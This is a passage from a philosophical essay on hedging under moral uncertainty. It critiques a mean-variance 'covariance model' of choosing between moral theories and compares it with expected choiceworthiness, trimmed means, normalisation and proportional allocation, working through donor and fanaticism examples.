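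40 − 34w − 0.12k(110w − 100)²,

which is highest at w = 0.909 − 0.0117/k. With k still at 0.1, she gives A 79%, up from 71%. So the stakes on T2 have grown tenfold, and she gives less to the charity that T2 favours. This happens because the penalty grows with the square of the stakes while EC grows only in proportion to them. A few pounds at B are now enough to balance everything she gives to A, and any more would count as a risk.

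The covariance model fails partly because we held k fixed. We took k = 0.1 from the square-root rule, which gives A only 18% after the change. Under that rule, k is 1 divided by twice the mean. The mean is now about 34, so k should fall to about 0.015. The covariance model then gives A 12%, which is at least on the right side. But a donor who has to reset k whenever the stakes change can't treat it as a settled attitude to risk.

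If there is a true exchange rate between the theories, multiplying T2 by 10 misdescribes them, and the model is no worse than MEC in this respect. If there isn't one, the best repair is to normalise the theories first, so that each has the same variance across the donor's options. This removes the factor of 10, and the division with no variance is again 50%.

The drawback is that her choice depends on which options she lists, even hopeless ones. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is unsure whether only humans matter morally or all sentient creatures do. He has four applications.

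| Application | All sentient creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the migraine research, because it is worse than the cash transfers on both views. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that including it greatly shrinks the normalised differences between the other three on the first view, which can change the decision. Suppose Abdullah splits his credence equally and is risk-neutral. Without the migraine application, one unit on the humans-only view counts for about 0.9 units on the other, and he should fund the disease programme. With it, one unit counts for about 6, and he should fund the cash transfers.

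One proposed repair is to equalise the variance only among options that no other option dominates. This keeps the rats from determining the choice between the other applicants, but it doesn't help when the new application is a serious contender. Exchange rates that shift from one choice to the next also produced the losses in Gustafsson's case.

### Where each theory puts its zero

Now suppose we add 10 to the value of every option on T1. An interval-scale theory allows this because the differences between options don't change. Under MEC, A scores 12 and B scores 10, so A still leads by 2. But giving a share w to A is now worth 10 + 10w on T1 and 10(1 − w) on T2. These are equal only when w is 0, so the division with no variance now gives A none of the money instead of half. The donor's score is 10 + 2w − 48kw², so with k at 0.1 she gives A 21% instead of 71%.

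The covariance model therefore needs level comparability, which MEC doesn't need. The levels matter only through the difference between them, because adding the same constant to both theories' values leaves the variance unchanged.

An obvious repair is to measure every option from a baseline, such as doing nothing. If doing nothing is also worth 10 more on T1, subtracting its value cancels the addition. But we then need a reason to prefer one baseline to another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt meet the same problem in a bargaining rule, which must measure each theory's gains from some point. Their candidates include doing nothing, the option that is best on non-moral grounds, the worst available result on each theory, and a lottery that selects each theory's top-ranked option with a probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory. They see no obvious fact that would decide between these,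 and the choice matters a great deal in the donor's case.

| Baseline | Its value on T1 and T2 | Share of A with no variance | Best share of A, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst available result on each theory | 0, 0 | 50% | 71% |
| Lottery weighted by credence | 6, 4 | 60% | 81% |
| Last year's gift, if it all went to B | 0, 10 | 0% | 21% |

The last row shows a bias toward the baseline. Any baseline has a gain of 0 over itself on every theory, so it has no variance. If the donor can also choose the baseline, she will stay close to it when she is very risk-averse. A donor who happened to support B last year would keep giving most of her money to B, even though she thinks T1 is more probable and the two theories have equal stakes.

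Using doing nothing as the baseline avoids this particular bias, and its meaning is fairly clear for a private donor, though less so for a government deciding whether to renew a lockdown that is about to lapse. A deeper difficulty is that measuring gains relative to doing nothing treats doing nothing as equally choiceworthy on every theory. Keeping the money is wrong on Singer's view but permissible on common-sense views, and setting its value at 0 on both hides that difference. The baseline therefore assumes a comparison of levels between theories, which the donor has to be prepared to defend.

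Comparing levels between theories would be easier if the theories had more structure. MacAskill and colleagues allow for theories that measure choiceworthiness on a *ratio scale*, which has a non-arbitrary zero. If T1 and T2 both had such a zero, lining up the zeros would be a natural way to compare levels, although this would still assume that the two zeros mean the same thing.

### When an improvement lowers the score

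The model can fail more seriously even when units and levels are fully comparable. Suppose an agent divides her credence equally between two theories, T1 and T2. One option is worth 1 on both theories, and another is worth 1 on T1 and 5 on T2. The second option dominates the first. Its EC is 3 and its variance is 4, so it scores 3 − 2k, while the first option scores 1. When k exceeds 1, the model ranks the dominated option higher.

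*Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences* (2025) gives the intuitive reason, which is that variance penalises upward deviations as well as downward ones. We can find exactly where the trouble starts. Raising an option's value on theory Tᵢ by a small amount changes its score at the rate

pᵢ·[1 − k·(CWᵢ − EC)].

This is positive only while the option's value on Tᵢ exceeds its EC by less than 1/k. With k = 1, increasing the T2 value of the option worth (1, 1) raises its score until the option is worth (1, 3). Further increases lower the score, which returns to its original value at (1, 5).

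The donor's case also has this problem. At k = 0.208, the value at which she divides her money 60:40, the limit 1/k is about 4.8. Giving everything to B is worth 10 on T2, which is 6 more than its EC of 4, so it exceeds the limit. If charity B became more efficient, so that her whole gift there was worth 11 on T2 and still nothing on T1, the score for giving everything to B would fall from 1.50 to 1.38.

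Economists have known of this problem for decades. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, trace the debate to the insurance theorist Karl Borch, who argued in 1969 that nobody could coherently rank gambles by mean and variance alone. They illustrate his argument with two lottery tickets. Each gives an even chance of losing 5, but one otherwise pays 25 and the other pays 45. Someone who claims to be indifferent between any two gambles with these means and variances must be indifferent between the tickets, which is absurd. The covariance model would even rank the worse ticket higher if k were above 0.05.

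Baron replied in 1977 that a ranking by mean and variance implicitly relies on a quadratic utility function, which rises to a peak and then falls. The ranking is coherent as long as no possible payoff lies beyond the peak. The corresponding repair is to use the covariance model only when no value exceeds an option's EC by more than 1/k. This restriction is easy to apply. But Johnstone and Lindley note that critics of quadratic utility especially object to excluding high payoffs, because a decision-maker may be most interested in those cases. In ethics, the restriction would exclude any option that is enormously valuable on an unlikely theory.

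Other repairs change the penalty. One uses the *semivariance*, which averages the squared shortfalls below the mean and ignores anything above it. With this penalty, a dominated option can still win. The option worth (1, 5) has a mean of 3, a shortfall of 2 on T1, and a semivariance of 2. With the same coefficient of k/2, its score is 3 − k, so the dominated option wins once k exceeds 2. Improving the option on T2 raises the mean, which increases the shortfall on T1 even though its value there is unchanged.

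Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, showed that replacing the semivariance with its square root, the *standard semideviation*, solves the problem if the coefficient on the square root is at most 1. Their result concerns a test that is easier to pass than dominance. One gamble passes it against another if every risk-averse person who prefers larger outcomes would find it at least as good. An option that dominates another always passes, so a rule that respects this test also respects dominance. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński warn that the result doesn't carry over directly to the semivariance. They also report an earlier finding that measuring shortfalls from a fixed target, instead of from the mean, is consistent with the same test. Improving an option on one theory can't move a fixed target, so it can't create a new shortfall.

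Finally, we can average a concave function of choiceworthiness. Any such function satisfies dominance if it always rises. The square root does, and so does the exponential function f(x) = −e^(−kx), which is the covariance model's closest relative. Johnstone and Lindley point out that when payoffs follow a normal distribution, the exponential function ranks gambles exactly as the mean minus k/2 times the variance does. Beliefs about moral theories won't follow a normal distribution, but for the donor the two rules nearly agree. The exponential rule has her give A a share of

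w = 1/2 + ln(1.5)/(20k),

or 70% when k is 0.1.

The table compares the repairs when k is 3. For the exponential rule, it gives the guaranteed value that would be equally good.

| Rule | Score of (1, 1) | Score of (1, 5) | Always satisfies dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | −3 | No |
| Semivariance | 1 | 0 | No |
| Semivariance below a fixed target of 3 | −5 | 0 | Yes |
| Standard semideviation, coefficient 1 | 1 | 1.59 | Yes |
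| Exponential function | 1 | 1.23 | Yes |

The fixed target requires someone to say what level of choiceworthiness is good enough under every theory at once. The semideviation needs no target, and its coefficient is a pure number that doesn't change when we rescale both theories together. But the semideviation makes the donor switch abruptly from giving everything to A, when the coefficient is below about 0.26, to dividing the money equally when it is higher. She never chooses a split in between, such as giving A 60% or 70%.

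The exponential function seems the best of these. It keeps the gradual response to k and needs no more information than the covariance model. With it, we can no longer use the convenient formula that calculates a whole portfolio's risk from pairwise covariances, but this hardly matters with a handful of theories, since the donor can calculate the average directly.

In 2009, Fabio Maccheroni and colleagues tried to repair the mean-variance rule without giving up the variance, by proposing a *monotone* version of mean-variance preferences. In effect, it lets an agent ignore any part of an option's value that lowers its score. With k = 1, the option worth (1, 5) then scores 1.5, the same as (1, 3), and so beats (1, 1). However, an option worth (1, 100) also scores 1.5. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) proves that an agent with Maccheroni's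 preferences can be indifferent between a gamble and a better one, and proposes a further modification to prevent this. An agent who wants to do what is right should hardly be indifferent to 97 extra units of good on a theory she thinks may well be true, so Maccheroni's version isn't a satisfactory repair for ethics.

### One choice at a time

None of these repairs helps with the next problem. Suppose again that the agent has equal credence in T1 and T2, and that k is 0.1. Today she can choose between an option worth 4 on both theories and one worth 10 on T1 and 0 on T2. The second has an EC of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 3.75, and she chooses the first. Tomorrow she chooses between another option worth 4 on both and one worth 0 on T1 and 10 on T2. She takes the 4 for the same reason. Over the two days she gets a total of 8 on each theory. If she had taken the risk both times, she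 would have got 10 on each.

She knows all this in advance, and she doesn't need to compare the theories to see that she has done worse on both. Gustafsson argues against My Favourite Theory using a principle that forbids following a plan when another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory one takes seriously, and her behaviour violates this principle. Unlike in his case, the exchange rate here is fixed and the agent learns nothing new. So a constant exchange rate protects someone who follows MEC but not someone who is risk-averse. The square-root rule leads to the same mistake, and so does the semideviation if its coefficient is above about 0.28.

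The natural repair is to apply the model to whole plans. The two risky options have a covariance of −25, so their risks cancel.

| Plan | Total on T1 and T2 | EC | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, then safe | 8, 8 | 8 | 0 | 8.00 |
| Risky, then safe | 14, 4 | 9 | 25 | 7.75 |
| Safe, then risky | 4, 14 | 9 | 25 | 7.75 |
| Risky, then risky | 10, 10 | 10 | 0 | 10.00 |

Considering covariance is most useful here, because neither option looks attractive by itself. The agent has to foresee tomorrow's choice when she makes today's, but she doesn't need to be certain it will arise. Suppose it will arise with probability q, whichever theory is true. Taking the risk today, and again tomorrow if she gets the chance, scores 3.75 + 5q + 1.25q². Playing safe both times scores 4 + 3.2q + 0.8q². The risky plan is better if q is more than about 13%.

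She does need a fairly good idea of what her later choices will be like, and few people have that over a lifetime. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss this problem by distinguishing *grand-world* models, which cover everything an agent will ever decide, from *small-world* models, which cover one decision. They accept that the grandest model is the most fundamental, but call it completely impractical. Since no small-world description is privileged, they argue that a usable theory should give much the same advice under many of them. The covariance model doesn't do this, whereas MEC does as long as each theory treats the decisions as separate matters, because averages add up.

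*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that, for the class of gambles it covers, expected value is the only measure that adds up across independent gambles and never ranks a gamble below one it dominates. No risk-averse rule has both properties on that whole class. The exponential rule has both when the possible values are bounded, as they are with a finite table of theories and options. Even then, moral choices aren't independent in the required sense. If T1 is true today it will be true tomorrow, so all the choices that depend on whether T1 is true are bets on the same event.

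Planning ahead also creates a problem that doesn't depend on ignorance. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed. If it lands heads, the agent achieves 20 on both theories and has no choice to make. If it lands tails, she chooses between (4, 4) and (10, 0). Before the toss, a plan to take (4, 4) on tails has an EC of 12 and a variance of 64, so it scores 8.80. A plan to take (10, 0) has an EC of 12.5 and a variance of 68.75, so it scores 9.06, and she should plan to take (10, 0). But if the coin lands tails and she applies the model afresh, (4, 4) scores 4 and (10, 0) scores 3.75, so she will want to abandon her plan.

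If she sticks to the plan, her reason is the 20 units she would have had on heads, which she can no longer get. That conflicts with what Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that what she ought to choose doesn't depend on options that are no longer feasible. If she doesn't stick to the plan, making it was pointless.

An agent who averages a concave function of her lifetime totals can avoid this conflict. Each result of the coin toss contributes its own term to the average, so what might have happened on heads has no effect on what is best on tails. She must still take her past choices into account. After taking (10, 0) today, she should take (0, 10) tomorrow because it makes her totals equal, whereas someone who played safe today should play safe tomorrow too. That seems acceptable, since a donor who has given generously to one cause often thinks it is time to support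 another. But it means that two people with the same credences and options can have different duties under the rule because of gifts they made years ago.

### What the covariances add

An investor estimates covariances from past returns, while the donor calculates hers from her credences and the value of each option under each theory. Her covariance matrix, the table of each option's variance and its covariance with every other option, therefore adds no information beyond those credences and values.

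Variance treats deviations above and below the expected value alike. Suppose an agent has 0.8 credence in T1 and 0.2 in T2. One option is worth 1 on T1 and 6 on T2, and another is worth 3 on T1 and −2 on T2. Each has an EC of 2 and a variance of 4, so the model is indifferent between them for every value of k. But the first option is safe and might be much better, while the second has a 20% chance of being seriously wrong, which is what most people who want to hedge fear. The exponential function favours the first option because it uses the values themselves, and the semivariance does so because it distinguishes the direction of deviations.

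The structure of the matrix is also much simpler than its size suggests. With only two theories, as we saw, any two options that vary have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. With more theories the correlations can take other values, but a similar limit applies. Write dᵢ for the difference between an option's value on Tᵢ and its EC. By the definition of EC,

p₁d₁ + … + pₙdₙ = 0.

Once we know n − 1 of these differences, we can work out the last. Every covariance depends only on the differences and the credences, so the matrix has a *rank* of at most n − 1, meaning at most n − 1 of its rows are independent and the rest are combinations of those.

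Suppose a foundation with credence in three theories is comparing 100 projects. Its covariance matrix contains 5,050 distinct variances and covariances, but two numbers per project are enough to calculate them all, because the matrix can have at most one fewer independent source of risk than there are theories. An investor's matrix can have many more, since many different things affect share prices.

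This makes offsetting risks easier to find. Take three theories with a credence of one-third each, and three projects that are each worth 9 on a different theory and 0 on the other two. Each has a variance of 18, and each pair has a covariance of −9:

| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 18 | −9 | −9 |
| Project B | −9 | 18 | −9 |
| Project C | −9 | −9 | 18 |

Every row adds up to 0, so a gift split equally among the three projects has no variance and is worth 3 on every theory. With three theories, any three projects can be combined in a way that has no variance, but that combination may be useless in practice because it can require the foundation to take money back from one project to give more to another.

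The values alone determine which divisions have no variance. An equal division between A and B would still have none if the donor's credence in T1 fell from 0.6 to 0.1. So the most cautious division doesn't depend on how probable she thinks each theory is. It depends entirely on comparisons of the theories' units and levels, which she may find much harder to make.

The matrix is still useful for inspecting a long list. A foundation that thinks it has spread its money widely may find that forty of its projects have correlations close to 1 with each other, because all of them depend on the claim that future people matter as much as present ones. It could then look for projects with low or negative covariances with that group, and ask whether each is worth funding for its own sake. The foundation doesn't have to choose a value for k to do this, but it still needs to compare levels across theories.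 In the donor case, for example, adding 20 to both charities' values on T1 changes the correlation between them from −1 to 1.

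## Theories with tiny credence and enormous stakes

The donor has substantial credence in both theories, and the stakes on each are equal. MEC is harder to accept when one theory is very improbable but has far higher stakes than the rest. When such a theory controls the decision, the problem is called *fanaticism*. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) gives an example with two options.

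| Option | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | Extreme theory (credence 0.00001) | EC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Second | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 |

The agent is 99.999% sure that the first option is better, but MEC favours the second, because a one-in-100,000 chance of a million is worth 10. If her credence in the extreme theory were a thousand times smaller, stakes a thousand times larger would have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines fanaticism as a general thesis: for any gain d and any probability p, however small, there is a finite gain large enough that a chance p of it is better than d for certain, and the same goes for losses. MEC implies this as long as choiceworthiness has no limits, because a chance p of any gain above d/p has an expected value above d.

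### Infinite stakes

Some theories seem to make the stakes infinite. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten people by telling a lie that mildly harms someone else. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which gives lying a value of 9.99, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which no consequences could justify a lie. If we represent that prohibition as a value of minus infinity, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is also minus infinity, and would be for any credence in the absolutist theory above 0. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would therefore require Doug to let the ten people die.

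MEC can't actually support that advice. He should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is absolutely wrong, so not lying has an EC of minus infinity as well. Any option has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, which leaves its EC undefined. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this "simply breaks MEC".

Ross suggested that an agent might either accept the fanatical verdict or have no more than infinitesimal credence in the theories that produce it. MacAskill and colleagues reject both options. Someone with zero credence in absolutism could never gain evidence for it, even if all her intellectual peers came to accept it after long reflection. Baker considers a number system that allows infinite quantities to be added and subtracted. This would make expected choiceworthiness (EC) well defined, but 1% of an infinite quantity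 would still outweigh every finite one.

MacAskill and colleagues also suggest a different calibration, in which the theories agree about how bad lying is but not about how good it is to save a life. Utilitarianism then values the ten lives far more than the lie, while absolutism uses them only to break ties. If Doug is unsure which calibration is right, he should lie as long as his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. Lying is the right answer, but it is strange that the ordinary version of utilitarianism, in which Doug has nearly all his credence, has no effect on the result.

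### Borrowing a solution from decision theory

MacAskill and colleagues' main reply is that the problem also arises outside morality. Someone deciding whether to go to church should have some credence that only churchgoers will reach an infinitely good heaven. Decision theorists have no wholly satisfactory way to keep that possibility from determining her choice, but any solution should work for moral theories too.

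Every solution seems to have a serious drawback. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any theory of the value of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Suppose someone has a certain gain and can repeatedly trade what she has for a much larger prize that is 1% less likely. After 1,146 trades, her chance of winning is below one in 100,000. If she prefers each new gamble to the last, and her preferences are transitive, she must prefer this long shot to the certain gain, which is reckless. If she refuses some trade to avoid a tiny increase in risk, no matter how large the next prize is, she is timid.

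One way to avoid recklessness is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Any threshold seems arbitrary, and the results depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. If an agent ignores theories with less than 1% credence, she will consider a theory with 1.5% credence, but if she splits it into two equally plausible versions, she will ignore both. She will also be indifferent between two options that differ only on a theory she ignores, even if one is far better on that theory. More sophisticated rules discount only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Petra Kosonen argued in 2022 that these rules expose an agent to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave her worse off for certain.

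Another objection to ignoring small risks is that they add up. Someone who ignores a one-in-1,000 risk on a thousand independent occasions has a 63% chance of suffering the loss at least once. This objection is weaker for moral theories, because choices that depend on the same theory aren't independent. If a theory has a one-in-1,000 chance of being true, that chance stays the same however many times someone ignores it. But an agent who spreads her credence over hundreds of unlikely theories might end up ignoring all of them.

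The other standard strategy is to limit how much any outcome can count. Baker illustrates it by applying the function

U(x) = 100·tanh(x/100)

to choiceworthiness. This is close to x when x is small, but levels off at 100 and −100. The million in Baker's example now counts as 100, so the first option scores 9.97 and the second about 5.

The function also hides differences between theories when the stakes on both are high. Suppose an agent has 0.49 credence in a theory on which the first option is worth 100,000 and the second nothing, and 0.51 credence in a theory on which the first is worth nothing and the second 10,000. The function counts both prizes as 100, so she should choose the second option, although ten times as much is at stake on the first theory. The function also implies that, if each life saved is worth 1, she should prefer a chance p of saving 265 people to a chance 0.99p of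 saving everyone on Earth. Any bounded function leads to some result of this kind.

We also can't simply require the theories themselves to be bounded. On total utilitarianism, another happy life adds the same value however many there are already, so an agent who takes that theory seriously has credence in an unbounded theory. Baker argues that if the limit instead reflects the agent's own aversion to risk, she should have some doubt about whether so much aversion is appropriate. She then thinks MEC may be correct, and under MEC the stakes are as large as they are on the extreme theory. She can set those stakes aside only if she holds that uncertainty about morality matters but uncertainty about decision rules doesn't.

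Some philosophers think we should accept fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, discusses a choice between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple argument for taking such chances. One option gives a benefit to one person in a million, chosen at random. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of giving everyone a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting under both options, so the second is better for everyone. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* adds that nobody can reject fanaticism in full generality without giving up acyclicity, a minimal dominance principle, or the principle that any outcome can be made better or worse. One objection to fanaticism is that a fanatic must sometimes prefer a gamble to every one of its possible results.

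These arguments apply to facts and moral theories alike, but the analogy is weaker when it comes to evidence. We usually have good evidence against outlandish factual claims, such as a mugger's promise to create astronomical value in return for a wallet. Baker points out that we have no similar evidence against an amplified moral theory, which has higher stakes than the original but ranks the options in the same way and for the same reasons. If an agent thinks that each tenfold increase in a theory's stakes is a tenth as probable as the one before, every version contributes equally to EC, and the total has no limit. To keep the total finite, her credence has to fall faster than the stakes rise, and it is hard to see why it should, except to avoid fanaticism.

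### Trimming the extremes

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) propose replacing the average. They treat moral uncertainty as a social welfare problem, where the task is to combine several people's welfare into one ranking of options. Theories take the place of people, and the agent's credences are the weights. They assume that all the theories share units, levels and a zero point.

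In one example, a firefighting robot has time to attend to only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, but there is a 50% chance that they have already escaped. On a utilitarian theory with credence 0.99, choosing the left room is worth −1 and choosing the right room −2. On a theory of absolute duties with credence 0.01, the same choices are worth −10,000 and −1,000. The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so a robot that maximizes expected choiceworthiness goes right.

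Szabo and colleagues call a group of theories *dominant* if the overall ranking matches the group's own ranking and differs from the one the remaining theories would give. Dominance can be harmless, as when an unlikely theory breaks a tie. A rule is *fanatical* at level c only if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add dominant theories with a total credence of at most c. If this holds for every c between 0 and 0.5, the rule is *Pascalian*.

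They prove that MEC is Pascalian. Suppose the options' averages on the existing theories all lie between −s and s. We add a theory with credence c that favours a different option and puts a gap of (2s + 1)/c between each option and the next. Multiplying by c leaves gaps of 2s + 1, which the existing averages can't reverse because they differ by at most 2s. *Maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest value on any theory is highest, is also Pascalian, since it ignores credences.

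Szabo and colleagues offer two alternatives. The *trimmed mean* ranks an option's values under the different theories, drops theories with a total credence of up to c from each end, and averages the rest. With c = 0.1, the theory of absolute duties drops out and the robot goes left. This rule is fanatical only at levels above c. The *weighted median*, which isn't fanatical at any level, uses the middle value, with at most half the credence on theories that give a higher value and at most half on theories that give a lower one.

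Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that when one theory has more than 0.5 credence, the median ignores all the others, however high their stakes. If an agent has 51% credence that intervening is worth +1 and 49% that it is worth −100, the median rule gives the same reckless verdict as My Favourite Theory. They therefore suggest moderate trimming, but do not settle how much.

If we trim whole theories, improving an option can also lower its score. Suppose T1, T2 and T3 have credences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and an option is worth 0, 1 and 100 on them. With c = 0.1, we drop T1, and the average of the other two is 67. If the option's value on T1 rises to 2, T2 now gives the lowest value but has too much credence to drop, so we keep all three theories and the average falls to 60.5. This calculation rescales the remaining credences to sum to 1. Szabo and colleagues' formal definition doesn't rescale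 them, but it can violate dominance in other cases. A simple repair is to remove exactly 10% of the credence from each end, taking only part of a theory's weight where necessary.

### Normalising the extremes

Variance normalisation also limits an extreme theory's influence. If a theory's values have a variance of 1 across n equally weighted options, no two options can differ by more than √(2n) on that theory. A theory with 1% credence can therefore change the difference between two options' scores by at most 0.02 when there are two options, and by about 0.14 when there are a hundred. That can still decide the choice between options that are nearly equal on the other theories. A theory with infinite values can't be normalised this way because its variance isn't finite, but MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating absolutism as only a ranking of options and using the Borda rule, which also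 limits its influence.

Baker objects that normalisation erases differences in stakes that ought to matter. Suppose an agent divides her credence equally between Singer's view and Dudeism, which is based on a character in the film *The Big Lebowski* and mainly teaches people to take it easy. She should surely spend far more of her time and money on helping others than on bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. After normalisation, however, the two views count equally in her decision.

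MacAskill and colleagues avoid this objection by normalising only theories they can't compare. For the same reason, normalisation doesn't solve the problem of fanaticism, which arises when one theory's stakes are enormous relative to another's. Anyone who thinks so has already compared the theories, so normalisation doesn't apply to them.

### What a variance penalty does

The covariance model penalises options whose value varies greatly between theories. This penalty can either increase or reduce an unlikely theory's influence, so it is not a reliable safeguard. In the table, doing nothing is worth 0 on both theories, and k is the agent's degree of risk aversion.

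| Option | Likely theory (0.99) | Unlikely theory (0.01) | EC | Variance | Doing nothing wins if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −50 | 0.49 | 25.7 | 0.038 |
| Second | −1 | 1,000 | 9.01 | 9,920 | 0.0018 |

MEC ranks both options above doing nothing, in line with the likely theory in the first case and the unlikely theory in the second. With k at 0.1, the value we used for the donor, the covariance model ranks both below doing nothing. The unlikely theory now determines the result in the first case but not in the second.

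To see the general pattern, suppose an option is worth a on the likely theory and a + D on the unlikely one, which has credence p. Its score is

a + pD − (k/2)·p(1 − p)·D².

If D is negative, the last two terms both lower the score, so a possible wrong counts for more than it does under MEC. If D is positive, the two terms have opposite signs, and the squared term outweighs the other once D is large enough. The unlikely theory can therefore add at most p/[2k(1 − p)] to the score, or about 0.05 when p is 0.01 and k is 0.1, but it can subtract any amount.

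The covariance model is therefore more fanatical than MEC about prohibitions. If an option is worth 1 on the likely theory and −999 on the other, MEC rejects it when p exceeds one in 1,000, while the covariance model with k at 0.1 rejects it when p exceeds about one in 51,000. The covariance model resists fanaticism about opportunities, but only because of the same fault that makes it violate dominance.

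Whether something counts as an opportunity or a threat also depends on where we put each theory's zero. If we subtract 1,000 from both options' values on the unlikely theory, the second option is worth −1 on the likely theory and 0 on the unlikely one, while doing nothing is worth 0 and −1,000. The difference in EC is still 9.01, but doing nothing now has the larger variance, so the agent should choose the second option for every value of k.

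The exponential function, −e^(−kx), fixes that fault but makes the fanaticism about prohibitions much worse. It has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. If k is 0.1, a credence of one in 10⁴⁴ that an option is worth −999 is enough to rule it out, even if the agent is otherwise certain that it is worth 1.

Baker's function has limits at both ends, so a theory with 1% credence can never add or subtract more than 1. But because the function levels off at the bottom, an agent who used it would be risk-seeking about grave wrongs, and would rather take an even chance of doing something worth −1,000,000 or 0 than do something worth −200 for certain.

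## Hedging without variance: shared portfolios, proportional splits and bargaining

To use the covariance model, the donor needs a common scale for her theories, a common zero and a value for k, her degree of risk aversion. Other ways of hedging require much less. The simplest is to look for a combination of projects that is better than doing nothing on every moral view she finds plausible, even if no single project is.

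### Combining projects so that their harms cancel

Suppose a donor takes two views seriously. On the human view, only human welfare matters. On the animal view, the suffering of farm animals matters most. A charity that raises incomes in poor countries is worth 10 on the human view, but −4 on the animal view, because people eat more factory-farmed meat as they get richer. A campaign for better conditions on farms is worth 8 on the animal view, but −2 on the human view, because it makes food more expensive. Doing nothing is worth 0 on both.

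Each project does harm on one of the views. But if she gives a share x to the income charity and the rest to the campaign, her gift is worth

- 10x − 2(1 − x) = 12x − 2 on the human view
- −4x + 8(1 − x) = 8 − 12x on the animal view.

Both values are positive when x is between one-sixth and two-thirds. An equal division, for example, is worth 4 on the human view and 2 on the animal view.

This works because the harms are small enough to offset. On the human view, the campaign does a fifth as much harm as the income charity does good. On the animal view, the income charity does half as much harm as the campaign does good. Some division will be better than nothing on both views whenever the product of these two fractions is less than 1, and here it is 0.1. If the campaign were worth −25 on the human view, the product would be 1.25, and no division would be better than nothing on both views.

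The donor doesn't need a variance, a value for k or even credences. Multiplying all the animal view's numbers by 10 leaves the range of acceptable divisions unchanged, so she doesn't need an exchange rate either. She can also allow for doubt about the facts by using the worst plausible figure for each effect. If the income charity might be worth as little as −6 on the animal view, the upper limit for x falls from two-thirds to four-sevenths.

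She does need a baseline, and it is not obvious why it should be doing nothing. A weaker rule, which only requires her to reject dominated options, needs no baseline. It rules out doing nothing, because an equal division is better on both views, but it allows her to give everything to one project. To rule that out as well, she has to insist on beating the baseline on every view, which looks more like a preference than a requirement of rationality.

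The method also allows a wide range of divisions, and in the original donor case it rules none out. Charities A and B both do some good on both theories, so every division is better than nothing.

A donor who can compare value across her moral views has less reason to combine projects. No mixture has higher expected choiceworthiness than its best part, so if she is maximizing expected choiceworthiness, she could simply fund that part. Combining projects is more useful when she has no exchange rate between her views, since she then can't tell which part is best.

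### Dividing money in proportion to credence

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from what they call *proportionality*, the more specific idea that someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. The donor should therefore give 60% to A and 40% to B.

Kaczmarek and colleagues think some philanthropists already divide very large sums in roughly this way. Their example is Open Philanthropy, which made grants on behalf of the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and called its approach "worldview diversification". As they describe it, the organisation divided its credence among several worldviews and allocated some resources to each. They find its rationale somewhat imprecise. The example is only loosely about moral uncertainty, since a worldview includes empirical beliefs as well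 as moral ones. Giving each worldview some resources is also not the same as giving each a proportional share.

Proportionality is attractive in the donor case because neither charity helps or hinders the other, and because both theories count the gift as important compared with the other choices she will face. Without such features, proportionality has two problems.

Proportional splitting gives no guidance when the options are indivisible. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless someone pushes George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path. An agent has 10% credence in a theory on which she should push him and 90% in one on which pushing him would violate his rights. She can't push him 10% of the way. Even if she could dangle his legs over the track and save one of the strangers, she would still be violating his rights.

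It also goes wrong in *Jackson cases* such as Susan's, where the agent knows that the sensible option is not the best one. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, ten giraffes are trapped in mineshaft A and twenty canaries in mineshaft B, and both shafts are flooding. The agent divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much.

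| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

If she treats her bricks as the resource and uses half of them as each view recommends, she partly blocks both shafts and kills all the animals. Proportionality goes wrong here because it depends only on what each theory recommends separately, not on what happens when she follows both at once.

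The same thing can happen with money. Suppose someone divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which tells her to fund fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is gravely wrong, which tells her to fund contraception. If she divides her money equally between the two, the gifts cancel out. Both theories imply she could have done some good by buying bed nets instead.

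### Bargaining from proportional shares

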